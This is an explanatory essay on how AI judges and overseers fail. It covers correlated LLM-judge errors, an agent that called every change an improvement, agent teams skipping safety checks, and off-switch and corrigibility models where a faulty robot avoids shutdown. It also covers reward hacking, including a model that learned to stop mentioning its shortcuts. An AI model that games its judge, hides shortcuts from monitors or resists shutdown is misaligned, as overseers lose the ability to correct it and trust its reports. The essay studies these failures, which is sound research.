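These studies used models that are now old, and multiple-choice tests may exaggerate the problem by offering everyone the same tempting wrong answer. But Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found much the same with somewhat newer models. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority opinion of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges whose average would be equally reliable:

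effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member alone 71.8 percent. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong in 9.1 percent of cases, compared with about 0.02 percent if they had been independent.

Some of those cases were ambiguous, so a model that disagreed with most people about them hadn't clearly made a mistake. But even where at least 80 percent of the people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

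Choosing judges from different companies helps only a little. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that pairing models across families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 but did not remove the shared blind spot. If two judges each miss 10 percent of flaws, that change would reduce the share both miss from 4.2 to 3.3 percent. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), two reviews by the same model shared 52 to 62 percent of their findings, compared with 37 to 46 percent for reviews by different models. Giving the same model a different context had no clear effect.

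A buyer also can't rely on a list of compatible judges, because a pair that is independent on one task may not be on another. In Kohli's test, Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies, had the most similar errors of any pair, with a correlation of 0.60. On the 62 tasks in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), their correlation was only 0.12, while a group of other leading models averaged 0.90 with one another. The studies used different measures, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

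A judge that starts out independent can also lose its independence by talking with the agent it is judging. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a post on the blog Strange Loop Canon, describes 150 cases in which an AI agent defended a decision without quite enough evidence for it. When the agent couldn't reply to the AI auditor's objections, the auditor wrongly approved none of 25 decisions. When the agent could reply, the auditor dropped its objections in 12 percent of cases without receiving any new evidence. A reminder to stay independent reduced this to 4 percent. The numbers are small (an auditor with a true error rate of 12 percent would still make no errors in 25 cases about 4 percent of the time), but the auditor had often seen the problem before the agent explained it away.

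### An agent that always reported progress

All these judges had their training in common, and they all read what an agent had produced without seeing how it turned out. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested how much that matters. They gave an AI agent a website's signup pages and asked it to increase the number of signups. The agent made six changes in each run, one at a time. Park and Choi varied only what decided whether to keep or undo each change and what feedback the agent then received.

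- In some runs, the agent's own report decided.
- In others, a stronger model decided. It read the agent's summary, the complete pages, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions told it to reject by default and warned that attractive additions can make a page slow and cost signups.
- In the rest, the number of signups decided. A simulation of visitors produced this number on a separate network that the agent couldn't reach.

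There were three runs of each kind, or 54 changes in all. The agent called every change an improvement, but the simulation showed that 56 percent had no benefit or did harm.

| What decided | Useless or harmful changes kept | Good changes kept | Highest average signups | Final average signups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | 100% | 100% | 95 | 77 |
| The stronger judge | 40% | 62.5% | 100 | 87 |
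| Measured signups | 0% | 100% | 113 | 113 |

The website started with about 33 signups, so every method produced a large gain, and the differences between methods appeared later. In one run where the agent judged itself, the first three changes removed obstacles and clarified the page, which raised signups from 33 to 104. The agent then added customer praise, an email box and a testimonial. It judged all six changes to be improvements, but signups fell to 91 after the last three.

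The stronger judge was more reliable than the agent's word, but not reliable enough. It passed 4 of the 10 harmful changes and rejected 3 of the 8 good ones. With so few changes, these results are also compatible with guessing. Its reasons were sensible. It approved a new banner and a list of benefits as a clean change that would make signing up easier, but the heavier page reduced signups by 23. It rejected two rewrites because it suspected broken links, but they would have added 15 and 16 signups.

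Park and Choi then changed the task so that anyone could judge success from the page alone. The agent now had to meet five requirements, such as including an email box and using 40 to 80 words. The same judge made no mistakes. The gap between judging the work and measuring the result disappeared, but half of the changes that the agent approved on its own report still achieved nothing. The judge could evidently check carefully, but on the first task it lacked the facts needed to settle the question.

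The gain from measurement also didn't depend on giving the agent detailed feedback. When Park and Choi returned only "accepted" or "rejected", without the number of signups, the final average was 110 instead of 113.

This was a pilot with one agent model, one judge model and three runs of each kind. The visitors were simulated and responded to only four features of the page, such as its size and the number of steps. Park and Choi chose how much each feature counted. The judge couldn't have deduced those choices from the page, so its failure was partly built into the task. Park and Choi reply that real websites are also unpredictable, and cite reports that around two thirds of the changes experts find plausible don't help in tests. That supports the direction of the result but not its size. The zero in the table follows from the acceptance rule, because a rule that accepts only measured gains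 can't accept a loss.

Park and Choi also changed their definition of a false success after drafting their plan for the experiment. The original definition counted only changes with exactly no effect, and by that definition no method would have accepted any false successes. The new one also counts harmful changes, which is reasonable, and they disclosed the revision. More importantly, they didn't test a judge who could see how earlier changes had turned out. Such a judge might have learned after a few failures that this website's visitors disliked heavy pages.

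Larger tests suggest that the problem isn't limited to one simulated website. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that reported success when a database showed that they had failed. On a set of tasks involving personal apps, the best AI judge scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges took long, complex sequences of actions as a sign of success. Simple statistical classifiers detected these failures reliably within each set of tasks, though they need examples with known results to learn from. Judges do better when they can see the result. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), where judges saw screenshots of an agent using a phone, the best ones were right 88 to 95 percent of the time on five tests. Some of their remaining errors involved changes that the screen didn't show, such as an item deleted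 from a database.

### More agents, fewer checks

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that teams of AI agents examined their results less often than an agent working alone. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, because treating the 27 patients out of 100 needed to reach 95 percent would cost $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how many cases to risk missing.

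In some runs, a single agent wrote the whole program, and in others, a manager divided the work among eight agents that used the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. Catching fewer cases also saves money, so this doesn't prove that the teams were worse programmers, but they made a choice that the same model avoided when it worked alone.

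Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on patient data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to fix it. The gap fell to 4 points when the researchers accounted for whether anyone tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

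This evidence is good but not conclusive. A language model with access to each run's outcome identified these behaviors from the agents' records. The runs in which agents tested the program may also have differed from the rest in other ways. In a second task, recommending news articles, teams again tended to do worse on safety, but missing checks explained the gap less clearly. The study used only Claude models.

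Adding reviewers didn't reliably help on either task, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. On the sepsis task, this brought teams back to the level of a single agent. The safety lead used the same model as the other agents, so it presumably had the same blind spots, but its role gave it a reason to look at the finished program.

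### A cleverer judge, a different judge or the result

The two-judge formula allows a rough comparison of second checks. If the judges have different miss rates, p and q, the chance that both miss a flaw is pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)). Suppose the planner misses 10 percent of flaws, as before, and the town can choose among four second checks.

| Second check | Flaws it misses alone | Correlation with the planner | Flaws that get past both |
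|---|---|---|---|
| An auditor much like the planner | 10% | 0.5 | 5.5% |
| A cleverer auditor | 5% | 0.5 | 3.8% |
| An auditor with different habits | 10% | 0.25 | 3.3% |
| A crude measurement of results | 30% | 0 | 3.0% |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a check can be worth having even if it is much less accurate than the person it checks. Here, a measurement that misses three flaws in ten is a better check than an expert who misses one in twenty, provided its misses are unrelated to the planner's. The calculation leaves out good plans that a check wrongly rejects, which could be a serious problem if the measurement is noisy.

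A more capable judge is the best choice when the work already contains the evidence and the difficulty lies in reading it, as with a contract or the page with five requirements. When success depends on how the world responds to the work, the judge's access to outcomes matters most. Park and Choi's judge was stronger than the agent and read everything, but none of that material showed what visitors would do.

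However, outcomes are only as useful as the measure that summarizes them. In one run, the agent removed the step that verified email addresses. The judge's objection that this would produce unverified signups may have been correct, but the simulation scored the change as a success because it led to seven more signups.

The auditor's errors most need to differ from the planner's when the result will arrive too late or not at all, as with the reservoir. The town should then look for an auditor who relies on different evidence from the planner and has made different mistakes. A different employer or a different brand of AI model is a poor substitute for either. To find such an auditor, the town can give the candidates and the planner old projects whose results it knows but they don't, and count how often each candidate catches what the planner missed.

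## When should an agent give way to its judge?

Suppose the town finds such an auditor, and she objects to a tunnel that the planner still wants to build. The planner can treat her objection as evidence and then decide, or let her decide. If her opinion takes no time or money to get, listening to it is almost always a good idea. Obeying her is riskier, because it helps only if she is right often enough. An overconfident planner will demand more accuracy from her than necessary.

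### Good's theorem

The tunnel will be worth $10 million to the town if the rock under the hill is sound, but the town will lose $8 million if it isn't. The planner thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the rock is sound, so the tunnel's expected value, in millions of dollars, is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8. Building nothing is worth zero, so the planner would build. With a free and perfectly accurate survey from a geologist, the planner could build only if the rock was sound, which would raise the expected value to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

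In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision for an agent that will use it well. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) explains that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why a probability based on more evidence is a better guide than one based on less. Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and Leonard Savage had made similar arguments earlier.

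The proof also covers unreliable information. Suppose the survey is wrong 20 percent of the time, whatever the rock is like. The table divides the value of each option between the two possible reports.

| Option | Survey reports sound rock | Survey reports unsound rock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0.48 × 10 − 0.08 × 8 = 4.16 | 0.12 × 10 − 0.32 × 8 = −1.36 | 2.8 |
| Don't build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
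| Choose after the report | 4.16 | 0 | 4.16 |

A planner who chooses now has to take one of the first two rows as a whole. A planner who waits can take the better entry in each column, and those entries can't add up to less than either row. In general, if f(j, k) is what option j contributes when the report is k, then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The two sides are equal if the same option is best after every possible report. For example, if the survey were wrong 40 percent of the time, the planner would build after either report, so the survey would make no difference and the value would still be 2.8.

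Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out that one of the proof's assumptions is that looking doesn't change the situation. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello checks that a match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, gives the milder example of a reader who wants to enjoy a crime novel's suspense and would be worse off for learning who did it.

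The proof of Good's theorem also assumes that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs correctly and then choose the best option. Skyrms's compulsive loser learns the facts and then picks the worst option, so he is better off ignorant. This assumption matters most for a biased agent. A planner who distrusts dams may misread a favorable report about one, and the theorem's guarantee does not cover that case.

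The agent's decision theory also matters. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is just as accurate about players who accept a free look inside the opaque box. Players who follow evidential decision theory know that they will take both boxes whatever they see, so they treat looking as a sign that the box is empty. By their own theory, looking reduces their expected winnings from $990,000 to $11,000, so they refuse to look.

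Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* describes a stranger failure, in which looking at the evidence makes a person's bets worse. A clock has no markings and a single hand, which can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance narrows the direction to the true one and its two neighbors. If the hand points to 53, the viewer is left with 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so the viewer wrongly thinks the number is probably even. The same error occurs wherever the hand points. A viewer offered bets on odd and on even, each costing 60 cents and returning $1 if it wins, would buy neither without looking but would always buy the losing one after a glance.

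This works only if viewers can't tell exactly which three directions their evidence leaves open, because otherwise they could work out the middle one. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence can be unclear in this way. Ahmed and Salow argue that Good's theorem depends on the answer, so the theorem is less obvious than it looks.

### The off-switch game

In Good's theorem the agent keeps the final decision. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot that can hand the decision to a human. The robot wants whatever is good for the human but isn't sure what that is. It has three options:

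- It can act at once, for example after disabling its off switch.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth zero.
- It can tell the human what it plans to do and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose a program has replaced the planner and proposes the tunnel, and the auditor has the off switch. Acting without waiting for her is worth 2.8. If she always knows whether the tunnel is good, waiting is worth 6, because she will stop the program only when the tunnel would do harm. Her decision works like the geologist's perfect survey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than the other options, and that it is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether the action would do good or harm.

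Now suppose that the auditor makes mistakes at a rate of e, both when the tunnel is good and when it is bad. The value of waiting becomes

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 8 = 6 − 9.2e

This is higher than 2.8 only if e is below 3.2/9.2, or about 35 percent. The more confident the program is, the lower this limit on mistakes becomes.

| Program's probability that the tunnel is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if e is below |
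|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 6 − 9.2e | 35% |
| 80% | 6.4 | 8 − 9.6e | 17% |
| 95% | 9.1 | 9.5 − 9.9e | 4% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | Never |

A program that is certain what to do gains nothing by waiting for an auditor, even a perfect one, and it loses if she ever makes a mistake. Sometimes the program is right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch, because it is nearly certain what it should do and the toddler is a very poor judge of that.

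They also have a formula for a robot whose beliefs about an action's value follow a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

σ² × r − |μ| × c

Here c is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and r is the average rate at which the human's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value. If something random, such as lightning, triggered the switch, r would be zero and waiting could only do harm. The robot has a reason to wait only because the human's decision carries information about the action.

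Obeying a judge is different from listening to one. If the auditor is wrong 40 percent of the time, a program that listens to her and then decides for itself still gets 2.8, but one that obeys her gets 6 − 9.2 × 0.4 = 2.32. If she is always wrong and the program knows it, her advice is as useful as a perfect survey, because the program can do the opposite of what she says, but obeying her would be worth −3.2. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, say that people defer to an expert when they would rather make any decision using the expert's opinions than their own. Deference can be limited to certain subjects. A person can defer to a forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas.

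A designer might try to make a program deferential by making it less sure of everything, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence warrants is less useful, especially if it has many options. Their model assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If there were another source, the robot might do better to disable its off switch, consult that source and then decide.

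An agent's private information can also cause problems. Suppose the program has seen a survey showing sound rock but cannot share it with the auditor. She may stop a good tunnel even if she reasons correctly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that an AI system that knows things the human doesn't can have a reason to avoid the off switch even if the human is perfectly rational. If the human is also fully informed, the system can always defer safely.

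### Is it a fault to disobey?

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) argues that some disobedience is desirable. A self-driving car should let its owner take over if she thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not let a child switch to manual driving by accident. In the paper's model, a human gives orders, and a robot uses them to infer what she wants. If she sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model of her is right, the best robot disobeys some orders and always does better than one that obeys them all.

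Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, replied that people need an off switch most when the robot's model is wrong. In his example, a robot can take a safe option worth 1, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. There is a 10 percent chance that a programmer has made a sign error, so that the robot values the −50 outcome at +54. A faulty robot takes the risky option whatever the human says. It therefore loses 50 in 5 percent of all cases, an average loss of 2.5, which the robot can't make up in the other cases because it never gains more than 2.

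Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it. The faulty robot treats the order to shut down as evidence about what the human wants. But it considers only two possibilities for what she wants, and it calculates that carrying on is good in both cases, so no order can persuade it to stop.

Carey then considered a robot that its designers have hard-coded to shut down on command. The human can order the safe option and shut the robot down if it disobeys. This policy is worth 1 if the robot works, which has a 90% chance, and 0 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 0.9. But a faulty robot may still find a way to avoid situations in which the switch works. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when nothing is wrong. A reward exactly equal to what the robot expects from carrying on removes that problem, but then the robot will avoid the switch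 for any small benefit. Carey prefers a small, separately verified module that can override everything else, in a system that has no incentive to remove it.

Milli and colleagues had also simulated robots with wrong models of what the human cared about. A robot whose model left out some of those things could do worse than a fully obedient one. A robot whose model included irrelevant factors obeyed more than necessary but still did better than the fully obedient one. They therefore advised designers to include too many factors rather than too few. They also proposed that the robot obey for a trial period, check how well its model accounts for the orders, and keep obeying if it accounts for them poorly.

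Carey objected that a wrong model can also spoil this test. Suppose a robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. During the trial the human keeps ordering the good action, and the robot predicts her orders perfectly. When it then acts on its own, it performs the bad action every time. The robot's model passes the test because, like Roxanne's fuel gauge, it is checked against records it helped to produce.

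*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes the dispute as being over whether ignoring a shutdown command is a feature or a bug. It can be either, depending on whether the robot is right about itself. *Human Control* (2023) proves that robots of this kind follow shutdown requests under four demanding conditions. For example, the human must never ask for a shutdown that isn't needed, and the robot must know what the human has observed.

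Whether the program should obey the auditor also depends on whose probabilities one uses. Suppose the program is 95 percent sure that the tunnel is good, the true chance is 60 percent, and the auditor is wrong 10 percent of the time. By the program's estimate, acting is worth 9.1 and waiting for the auditor is worth 8.51, so it acts. At the true probability, acting is worth only 2.8 and waiting is worth 5.08, so the program's overconfidence leads it to ignore the auditor when it needs her.

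The program can't correct this by repeating the calculation, but a designer can allow for it in advance. A rule of always obeying the auditor gains 2.28 if the program is overconfident in this way, and loses 0.59 if its 95 percent confidence is justified. The rule therefore improves the expected result if the chance of overconfidence is above 0.59/(0.59 + 2.28), or about 21 percent. A record of how often the program has been right when it was 95 percent confident would help the designer estimate that chance. For now, Milli and colleagues also want robots to err on the side of obedience, so the disagreement is smaller in practice than in theory.

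### A misleading warning about sound reasoning

Sometimes a judge finds no fault in a plan but has evidence that the planner's reasoning is unreliable. In *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, Christensen describes a pilot, Amelia, who calculates from her instruments that she has enough fuel to reach Sitka. She then notices that she is at 11,000 feet, where pilots run a high risk of hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs thinking without making people feel impaired. Her mind is in fact clear and her calculation is right, but she cannot know this.

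If Amelia accepts the warning and still believes she has enough fuel, philosophers call her epistemically akratic, meaning that she holds a belief she thinks she isn't justified in holding. In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) distinguishes three positions on such cases.

- **Give up the belief.** Richard Feldman, David Christensen and Sophie Horowitz hold that the warning takes away Amelia's justification, even though it is misleading. She should become less confident about the fuel.
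- **Give up the doubt.** Michael Titelbaum holds that nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires. Amelia's reasoning was sound, so she should not conclude that it wasn't.
- **Keep both.** Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, Allen Coates and Brian Weatherson hold that the instruments can justify Amelia's belief about the fuel while the altimeter justifies her belief that she has no such justification.

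Christensen thinks Amelia should give up the belief because she has to judge her own reliability without relying on the reasoning that the warning calls into question. Otherwise, she could argue that the instruments show she has enough fuel, that this is what she calculated, and that hypoxia therefore hasn't affected her calculation. This is bootstrapping, since it uses the calculation as evidence of its own reliability.

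Christensen's view has odd consequences. Someone on the ground with the same readings, formula and information about the altitude could be confident that Amelia has enough fuel, though Amelia can't. Suppose also that she correctly deduces a third fact from two on a friend's note. If she trusts the note but doubts her deduction, she becomes less confident in the third fact than in the two that guarantee it, which breaks the rules of probability. Christensen accepts that she can't meet every requirement of rationality at once, but still thinks heeding the warning is the better choice.

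The other positions have odd consequences too. In an example that Christensen adapts from Horowitz, a detective named Sam works late and concludes that Lucy stole some jewels. His reliable partner then tells him that he almost always misreads forensic evidence late at night. If Sam believes his partner but doesn't change his mind about Lucy, he is confident that she did it while admitting that the evidence probably doesn't show this. Titelbaum's view avoids that combination, but it is hard to apply, because Sam would need to know whether tonight is one of the rare nights when he read the evidence correctly.

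Someone who can't tell good warnings from bad ones can still choose a general policy. Agolli imagines 1,000 warnings, of which 900 are accurate, and scores +1 for keeping a well-founded conclusion, −1 for keeping an ill-founded one and 0 for giving one up. Giving up every conclusion scores 0, and keeping them all scores 100 − 900 = −800. Even Lasonen-Aarnio, who thinks a belief can remain justified after a misleading warning, criticizes people who habitually ignore warnings. It would be better to ignore only the misleading ones, but she doubts that people normally can, because they would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to notice.

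### When a reliable critic is usually wrong

Agolli argues that some AI agents might be able to do this. His example is an agent with two separate processes. One decides which conclusions to keep, using an internal signal that is present in 95 percent of the cases where the reasoning was sound and 5 percent of those where it wasn't. The other, the agent's self-assessment, judges whether a conclusion is justified. It can't use the signal but has some evidence of its own, such as an imperfect check of the reasoning. The table shows the results for the 1,000 conclusions.

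| Does the agent keep the conclusion? | Self-assessment | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Approves | 38 | 1 |
| Yes | Rejects | 57 | 44 |
| No | Approves | 2 | 19 |
| No | Rejects | 3 | 836 |

The agent keeps 95 well-founded conclusions and 45 ill-founded ones, so it scores 95 − 45 = 50. If it has to drop every conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, it keeps only the 39 in the first row, and its score falls to 38 − 1 = 37. The score falls even though the self-assessment looks like an excellent judge. It is right in 920 cases, approving 40 sound pieces of reasoning and rejecting 880 unsound ones.

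This happens because a veto matters only when the agent would keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects. Most of the self-assessment's good record comes from the last row, where it rejects 836 ill-founded conclusions that the agent has already dropped, so a veto changes nothing there. A veto affects only the 101 conclusions in the second row. The signal has already removed most of the ill-founded conclusions from that group, so 57 of the 101 rejections are mistakes.

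Agolli chose the numbers to show that this is possible, and the result depends on how bad the errors are. If keeping an ill-founded conclusion does w units of harm instead of 1, the 101 disputed conclusions are together worth 57 − 44w, which is negative when w is above about 1.3. A town that loses much more from a bad dam than it gains from a good one should therefore accept the critic's veto, even if the critic is wrong in most disputed cases.

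The example also assumes that the agent has a useful signal that it can't draw on when assessing itself. Agolli cites work by Orgad and colleagues, who trained a simple classifier on a language model's internal states. On one set of questions, the classifier scored 0.85 at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74. Other studies found that a model's internal confidence predicts whether it will stick to an answer when challenged. But these studies measured whether answers were correct, not whether the reasoning was sound, and Agolli acknowledges that nobody has shown that any current system has the combination he describes.

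The rejections are still useful even though the agent shouldn't always follow them. Among the conclusions it keeps, 44 in 101 of those its self-assessment rejects are ill-founded, compared with 1 in 39 of those it approves. Suppose the agent now has to report its conclusions, with sound and unsound reports scored as before, and can give up 0.2 of its score for a check that reveals for certain whether the reasoning was sound.

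| What the agent does with the 140 conclusions it keeps | Score for its reports |
|---|---|
| Reports only those that the self-assessment approves | 37 |
| Reports all of them without checking | 50 |
| Checks all of them and reports the sound ones | 67 |
| Checks only the disputed ones | 73.8 |

The agent does best if it uses its self-assessment to decide what to check. It couldn't do this if its designers had trained the self-assessment to approve every conclusion the agent keeps. The agent would then stop disagreeing with itself, but it would also lose its best guide to which conclusions need a second look.

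Agolli also describes a case in which an agent should give way to its self-assessment. An auditing agent reports a double payment because two ledger entries share an identifier, but identifiers in that ledger aren't unique, so its self-assessment is right to object. From the outside, this looks the same as a disagreement in which the self-assessment is wrong. Agolli proposes that an objection should always prompt further scrutiny, but should force the agent to drop a conclusion only if there is evidence that doing so improves results among the conclusions it would otherwise keep.

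Likewise, to decide whether its auditor should have a veto, the town needs to know how often she is right about plans that the planner would have gone ahead with. It can estimate this from the old projects it tested her on when choosing her. Her overall record is a poor guide because it includes all the bad plans that the planner would have rejected anyway. Once she has a veto, the town can keep learning by letting a few of the cheaper disputed projects go ahead.

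## How do AI developers judge work that they cannot check themselves?

The town can test its auditor on old projects before giving her a veto, and AI developers can likewise test a judge on tasks with known answers. Developers then use the judge's verdicts to train the AI system, as well as to approve or reject single choices. A planner who took a million plans to the same auditor, and changed a little after each verdict, would become very good at getting her approval. Whether the plans also got better would depend on how she judged them.

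### How a judge enters training

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning, and each round goes roughly as follows.

1. The model writes several answers to a question.
2. A judge gives each answer a reward.
3. The training program subtracts the average reward from each one. It then adjusts the model to make answers that beat the average more likely and the others less likely.

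If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, the model becomes more likely to write answers like the first two, which scored above the average of 0.5. The adjustment depends only on the rewards, so it reinforces whatever the judge rewarded, whether that was sound reasoning or a confident tone.

People can act as the judge by comparing answers, but training produces far more answers than they can read. Developers therefore collect a limited number of comparisons and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. It gives every answer a score, and developers commonly fit the scores so that

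probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

where a and b are the scores of answers A and B. Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of 1 means 73 percent and a lead of 3 means 95 percent. The reward model can then score answers that nobody has read. But it predicts what raters would prefer, which isn't always what is correct, and it has little to go on when an answer is unlike any that they compared.

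Developers can also give an ordinary language model written instructions and let it judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), consider it natural for a company to train each new model with the previous one as judge. They warn that judges of both kinds tend to give high rewards to flattery, bragging and misleading answers.

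In mathematics and programming, a computer can often compare the final answer with a known one or run the code on tests. These checks are objective, but they cover only part of the goal. Faulty reasoning can produce the right answer, and code can pass every test but fail on an untested input. Physical tasks have the same problem. Jaiswal (2026), in *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI*, describes AI agents that adjusted how a simulated robot learned to insert a plug. When the agents rewarded the robot for pushing the plug through, its best rate of full success rose from 0.78 to 1.17 percent. When they asked for a deeper push, the reward rose again but the success rate fell.

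### Training hard against a flawed judge

Suppose the auditor approves 90 percent of good plans and 20 percent of bad ones, but a long technical appendix raises her approval rate for bad plans to 95 percent. At first, 70 percent of a program's plans are good, and it never adds an appendix. She judges 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 87 percent of its plans correctly, and its average reward is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

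The program's reward would rise to 0.90 if it learned to write only good plans, and to 0.95 if it learned to write only bad plans with long appendices. Training that only raises the reward therefore favors the bad plans, and she would judge only 5 percent of those correctly. The test that put her accuracy at 87 percent was sound, but it used plans the program wrote before training.

When an AI agent is trained on a judge's scores, training selects for whatever the judge overestimates. Developers call this reward hacking. It resembles the optimizer's curse, in which choosing the highest-rated option tends to select an overrated one, except that the agent can keep producing more of what the judge overrates.

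Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each answer, and the reward was the share of votes in favor. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to monitor training. The reward kept rising, while accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6 percent and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became steadily less correlated with the truth. A developer without the answers would have seen only the rising reward and would not have known when to stop training.

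For comparison, the same model reached 77.3 percent when trained with a program that checked final answers. But with this program, the gap between rewards on training problems and on new ones was wider than with the AI judge, so more of the model's gains applied only to problems it had practiced on.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers look through models' written reasoning for signs of shortcuts, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. If they penalize a model whenever such a sign appears, the model can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them.

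*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which Google accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. The table shows the changes during training, as reported in a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

| Measure | Change during training |
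|---|---|
| Talk of shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement while the problem got worse. If the second measure tracks the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from 11 to about 46.

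In a comparable run where the penalty didn't depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This suggests that penalizing the reasoning made the model stop mentioning them, though Google analyzed a small run that wasn't part of any product. Google cites the case as a reason not to penalize its models' reasoning. The reasoning is useful to a judge partly because the model gains nothing by making it look good, which is no longer true once the reasoning can be penalized.

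### A model as its own judge

A model can also supply its own reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and treated its most common answer as correct. Each attempt received a reward of 1 if it matched that answer and 0 otherwise.

Training a model to give its most common answer can raise its accuracy. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60 percent of the time on 70 percent of problems, and 20 percent of the time on the rest, where it usually gives one particular wrong answer. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 48 percent. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy rises to 70 percent. It has learned no new mathematics, but it now always gives the right answer on problems where it used to do so most of the time. On the other problems it is now always wrong,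 though it used to be right a fifth of the time. It earns a perfect reward on both kinds of problem.

*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such rewards drive the probability of the model's most likely answer toward 1, whether or not the answer is right. This is a very pure example of premise 2 of the argument for an external judge, because the same tendencies produce both the answers and the vote.

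In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, the model's accuracy on three competition tests peaked at about double its level before training. On two of the three training sets, this peak matched the accuracy from training on the correct answers. On the third and hardest set, with 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly 75 percent of what training on correct answers eventually achieved, and then collapsed. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. This earned the highest possible reward, because the reward depended on how often the model's answers to a problem matched each other.

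Shafayat and colleagues found ways to prevent or delay this.

- They could stop training at the peak. To find it, they needed correct answers to only 1 percent of the problems in the hardest set, which is about 174.
- They could take the majority answers from the original model once and never update them. Training was then stable and worked about as well.
- They could train only on the easiest third of the problems. The model's agreement with itself was good enough to identify them, so this needed no correct answers.

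The first remedy brings back external evidence, though even a small amount helps a lot. The other two use none, but they work by limiting how far the model can move from its earlier judgments, which also limits what it can learn.

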